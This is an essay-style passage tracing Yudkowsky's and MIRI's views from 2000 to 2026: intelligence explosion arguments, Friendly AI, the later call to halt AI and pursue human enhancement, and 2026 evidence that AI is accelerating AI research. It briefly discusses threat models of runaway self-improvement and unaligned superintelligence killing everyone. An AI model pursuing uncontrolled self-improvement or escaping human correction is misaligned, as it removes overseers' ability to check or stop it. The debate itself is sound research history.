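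Yudkowsky described three possibilities. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", because each further gain requires exponentially more work. Attempts to enhance people would also disappoint, because the problems are hard for any mind that works on them. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. With k well above 1 there is an "intelligence explosion", which he thought most likely. He argued that gains in intelligence had not become drastically harder, since evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that humans had never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. But he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

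His reactor example also shows that the size of the returns is separate from the time they take. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, each generation of enhanced people might produce a better one, with k above 1, and still fall far behind AIs that had the same k but took much less time over each round.

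### AI research in 2026

Yudkowsky no longer considers his 2002 theory useful for building AI. The systems that succeeded are neural networks. The chapter had classed these among simple, general-purpose tools that were no substitute for a mind with many specialized parts. Developers train neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of writing their abilities by hand.

A trained network consists of billions of numbers that researchers can inspect but only partly understand. An AI therefore has no readable program to edit, which weakens the argument from access. To get a better system, people and AIs improve the training methods, data and hardware, then train a successor. This cycle also has two stages, but each round takes months instead of decades.

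There is now evidence that AI is shortening the rounds of improvement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it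 supports the conclusion.

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a factor of about twelve.

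The doubled pace could be a large one-time gain, so it does not by itself show runaway self-improvement. For self-improvement to continue, faster progress has to produce AIs that speed up progress again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project read this evidence differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If so, about 40% of current progress depends on AI, which would put the company near the last of Yudkowsky's four stages. They now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance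 that AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. They published the update quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and could not settle why their model had been wrong.

In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AIs with a fixed supply of computing power could keep improving their own software through many rounds, or would soon run out of gains. This is the old question about k, and Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too limited to justify much confidence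 in runaway improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040.

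## Why did the Institute choose to build and align AI, and why did Yudkowsky later turn to enhancement?

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky had been less sure a year earlier, when he gave only even odds that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but he did not think waiting would improve those odds.

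After the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky added a note to "The Plan to Singularity" that called much of it obsolete. A private team would now develop the seed AI in three stages, instead of volunteers and an open-source industry. Yudkowsky believed he understood the design better and could manage with fewer resources, but he kept the open-source industry as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

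In public, the Institute did not rule out routes other than AI. In an April 2004 blog post, *The Singularity Institute*, Nova quotes a description in which the Institute listed brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, and AI as possible ways to create smarter-than-human minds, without ranking them. Yudkowsky had called AI "the best candidate for creating the Singularity" in his plan.

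### Human-born and AI-born minds

An enhanced person starts out with human feelings and loyalties, but that may not make enhancement safer than building AI. Vinge, who thought enhancement was the easier route, could not conclude that it was also clearly safer, though he had hoped it would be because people would take part in the change themselves. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". He also doubted that governments could prevent superhuman intelligence, because its military and economic advantages were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

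Yudkowsky doubted that a mind's origin mattered once it had matured. But in his plan he supposed, for the sake of argument, that minds that began as humans would probably be nicer than those that began as AIs, and asked whether people who believed this should try to sabotage AI projects. He answered that they should not, writing, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all". A fight between supporters of the two routes, he argued, would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

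Yudkowsky's argument against sabotaging AI required an AI Singularity to be reasonably likely to go well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without sabotage there is a 40% chance of an AI Singularity, a 10% chance of one through uploading, and a 50% chance of war. Sabotage changes these to 25%, 12% and 63%. If both kinds of Singularity are good, sabotage lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 37%. But if the AI would kill everyone, only uploading leads to a good outcome, and sabotage raises that chance from 10% to 12%. The argument also gave no reason against spending more on enhancement, since it applied only to obstructing AI.

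At this stage he also regarded regulation as an obstacle. The plan advised supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if governments passed them. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, "if necessary, China".

### Designing a Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a human-level or superhuman AI would benefit the world, and described the design features he thought would make it benevolent. He also analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. If the design determines whether an AI is benevolent, programmers can improve the odds, so it is worth taking time to get the design right.

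The change took a few years. According to MIRI's 2024 history, Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and the Institute made what is now called alignment its main concern around 2003. Alignment means giving an AI goals that are good for people and making sure it keeps them.

This could have been a reason to favour enhancement, since a decent person already has the values that a programmer would have to work out how to put into an AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) recalls urging the Institute in 2004 to publicize the dangers of unsafe AI and explore other routes, including intelligence amplification once the technology for it existed. The Institute instead kept its plan to build an AI, but now aimed to make it Friendly.

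### The 2008 case against waiting for enhanced people

Yudkowsky explained this choice most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in August 2006 and published in a collection on global catastrophes (Yudkowsky, 2008). He assumed that somebody would eventually create a mind beyond the human range. If that went well, the new mind could help people with later dangers, so the key question was which kind of mind would come first.

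To show that enhanced humans were unlikely to come before AI, Yudkowsky took what he called a deliberately extreme case, in which scientists upload a person and gradually upgrade the copy. The computer running the copy would need far more useful computing power than the brain has, because it would have to simulate every biological detail that affects thought. Scanning the brain would probably require nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains together. Before anyone could make such a scan, researchers would have spent years studying detailed images of working neural circuits. To upgrade the copy, they would need to understand how its parts produce intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that by then someone could already have built an AI. He compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build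 the aeroplane.

The argument is strong against upgraded uploads but weaker against genetic methods, because a doctor can choose an embryo by its genes without knowing how those genes affect thought. Yudkowsky also assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Developers have since trained capable neural networks without that understanding. This helped AI arrive sooner, as he expected, but without the knowledge he was counting on to make it Friendly.

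Yudkowsky thought milder enhancement would be of little use. Caffeine might help some people think, but it would not make anybody much smarter than Einstein. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 would be far easier than raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range, but it would give humanity no new ability. He suggested that unless a method produced a mind smarter than any human, the same effort might be better spent on finding an exceptional person and setting them to work on the problem.

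Yudkowsky argued that more radical enhancement could threaten a person's sanity. The parts of the brain, he said, work properly only within narrow limits, and merely changing the balance of its chemical messengers can trigger schizophrenia. The danger would grow as a person moved further from the normal human design. An enhanced person who turned out to be malevolent might be clever enough to build a self-improving AI.

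Yudkowsky thought enhanced humans and AI each had an advantage when it came to benevolence. A kind human starts with all the moral complexity that people mean by "friendly", which an AI's designers would have to supply. But those designers could build in safety margins and make the AI's goals stable under self-improvement, whereas natural selection had done neither for the brain.

The main reason Yudkowsky gave for his own career was still timing. He feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse to approve experiments on people, and that even geniuses would need years to learn their subject. He therefore rejected any plan that would end in disaster if enhancement took longer than AI. He reasoned that working on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI proved much harder than enhancement, but that waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI proved easier.

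This reasoning holds only if work on Friendly AI does not also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a better technique.

Yudkowsky did not see stopping AI as a realistic alternative. He argued that a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but that halting one usually requires everyone to cooperate, which is usually impossible. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues similarly thought treaties would be hard to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages. They still listed emulating the brains of people with known motives as a possible route to safe AI, but the Institute's main approach was to promote Friendly AI. In Open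 Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem on its own, and described the mission as "just go do it".

### Was the plan to build an AI a mistake?

Dai argues that people could have seen this was a bad plan even before they knew how hard alignment would be. A small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. It would therefore have had to either abandon its AI at the last moment, making the project pointless, or switch it on recklessly. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. And the AI would have depended on the team's own answers to disputed questions in moral philosophy.

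Dai adds that the plan predictably inspired competitors. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One reader replied to Dai that this influence came from Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, and that the Institute could have tried to build an AI without them. DeepMind also pursued a very different line of research. As the reader understood it, Yudkowsky thought the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse.

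Still, the DeepMind case weakens the claim that working on Friendly AI could do little harm, because Yudkowsky, by promoting his cause, helped start one of the companies he later wanted governments to stop.

### The turn to enhancement

By 2020 MIRI's leaders had concluded that a research programme they began in 2017 had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way to escape it through hard work alone. Writing in *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI systems.

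A halt would achieve little if people were no closer to solving alignment when it ended. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that he did not expect a solution within a few years and hoped human intelligence enhancement would work. He later summarized his advice to humanity as "back off and augment". He did not think researchers could learn what they needed from AIs weak enough to be safe, or work it out on paper. According to a footnote to MIRI's 2024 strategy, he and Nate Soares, then a fellow leader of the organization, both wanted people to stop attempting alignment at their present level of ability and let smarter or uploaded people take over the problem.

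In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they favour enhancement. They think that alignment can be solved, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they had found out how to make gold. Chemists could learn from such mistakes, but one mistake with a superintelligence might kill everybody.

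They also don't think people can leave the problem to AI. An AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer. They point out that humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves and stop being systematically overconfident. They could then design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, instead of training one and hoping it turns out well. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such a group might try to seize power, but they think the risk is manageable if its members start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They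 say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they also recommend investing in other alternatives to AI.

Several of Yudkowsky's premises had changed since 2000, but he still did not expect enhancement to win a race against AI.

| Question | Around 2000 | 2006–2010 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will AI turn out? | Even odds of benevolence, by his 1999 estimate | Disaster, unless its designers make it Friendly | Everyone dies if anybody builds it with present methods |
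| Can today's researchers align it? | Nobody can do much to change the odds | Perhaps, and they should try | No |
| Can governments stop it? | Supporters should resist attempts to | Almost certainly not | Probably not, but they should try |
| Can enhancement win a race against AI? | Unlikely, because AI is easier to speed up | Probably not | No |

Yudkowsky's view of governments changed less than the call for a moratorium might suggest. MIRI's leaders wrote in their 2024 strategy that policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan they knew of looked even less likely to succeed. They had lost hope in technical work, and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected.

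The supplement also partly answers the 2008 worry about sanity by proposing a smaller enhancement. If the danger grows with distance from the normal human design, going a step or two beyond Einstein should be much safer than becoming a superintelligence. That answer does not cover uploading, which the 2024 footnote gives as its example of enhancement. One reader of the MIRI strategy objected that even the kindest person, once uploaded and raised to superintelligence, could accidentally destroy everyone else over millions of years of subjective time.

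Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people could not win a race against AI companies. They want many enhanced people to have years or decades to work on alignment, so they insist that the companies shut down first. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to relying on enhancement because he thought AI would probably arrive first, a problem he now proposes to solve by stopping AI.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

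Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification, defended it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He admits he favours it partly because Yudkowsky does. His quickest argument is a "reversal test", which Bostrom had used in discussing enhancement. Few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising human intelligence would probably help.

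Benson-Tilsen's more substantial argument is that good outcomes need more thought than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but healing one by surgery takes training. Similarly, people can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, because their failures along the way do not kill them. But they may get only one attempt at a safe superintelligence, so they must understand the problem beforehand. He concludes that extra intelligence would help people who want to do good more than it would help people who are merely reckless.

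He also expects smarter researchers to be better at foreseeing the consequences of their work. He argues that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings against building superintelligence if they came from large numbers of obviously smarter people. And if human geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he argues against his own position, although he does not believe all of the argument. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to people of good character would be impractical and unfair. The extra geniuses would choose their own work, and many might choose AI. Cleverer people would greatly speed up research into new kinds of AI, which depends heavily on difficult ideas, but would speed up regulation much less, because it depends more on persuasion, negotiation and time.

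Human enhancement might also help alignment less than it helps the research that makes AI more capable. A researcher who builds a more capable system can test it at once, combine it with other people's methods and divide the work among many teams. In alignment, however, the hardest problems may not appear until a dangerous AI exists. Progress often consists of learning why an approach cannot work, and each new researcher has to absorb those lessons before adding to them. Progress may also depend on patience and humility, which enhancement aimed at IQ would not necessarily increase.

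This list counts against the reversal test, because laws and institutions are adapted to people as they are now, and a rapid change could weaken them even if a more intelligent society would eventually be safer. There is also some evidence against the hope that smarter people will see the danger. A commenter on the list observed that millions of people with very high IQs have had years to hear about the risk, yet almost none work on it. Another reader made the same point in reply to Dai, and added that existing geniuses had probably done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. If more geniuses would only speed up both kinds of work, the outcome would be the same but arrive sooner.

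A halt would change this comparison, since enhanced people could work on alignment while nobody was allowed to train a more powerful AI. But enhancement would most speed up the search for new theories of AI, and a halt would be hardest to enforce against that work. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but people can explore new theories on ordinary computers, as Benson-Tilsen notes. Enhancement could therefore undermine the halt that Yudkowsky's plan depends on.

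The halt would also have to last a long time. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's list guessed that a gain of even 20 or 30 IQ points was about fifty years away, because doctors would have to see one slightly modified generation grow up safely before they changed the next one further. A more hopeful reply was that, with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might develop strong genetic methods within five or ten years. Even then the children would need 20 to 25 years to grow up and learn the field, so they could not start work until the 2050s. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI of general human ability within ten years. On those estimates, governments would have to hold back AI for about two decades before the first enhanced researchers could begin, and for longer while they worked. Brain implants or drugs that improved adults would shorten the wait, but nobody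 has shown that either can produce such a large gain.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who dislike human enhancement to join them in shutting down frontier AI development, and to argue about enhancement once the immediate danger has passed.
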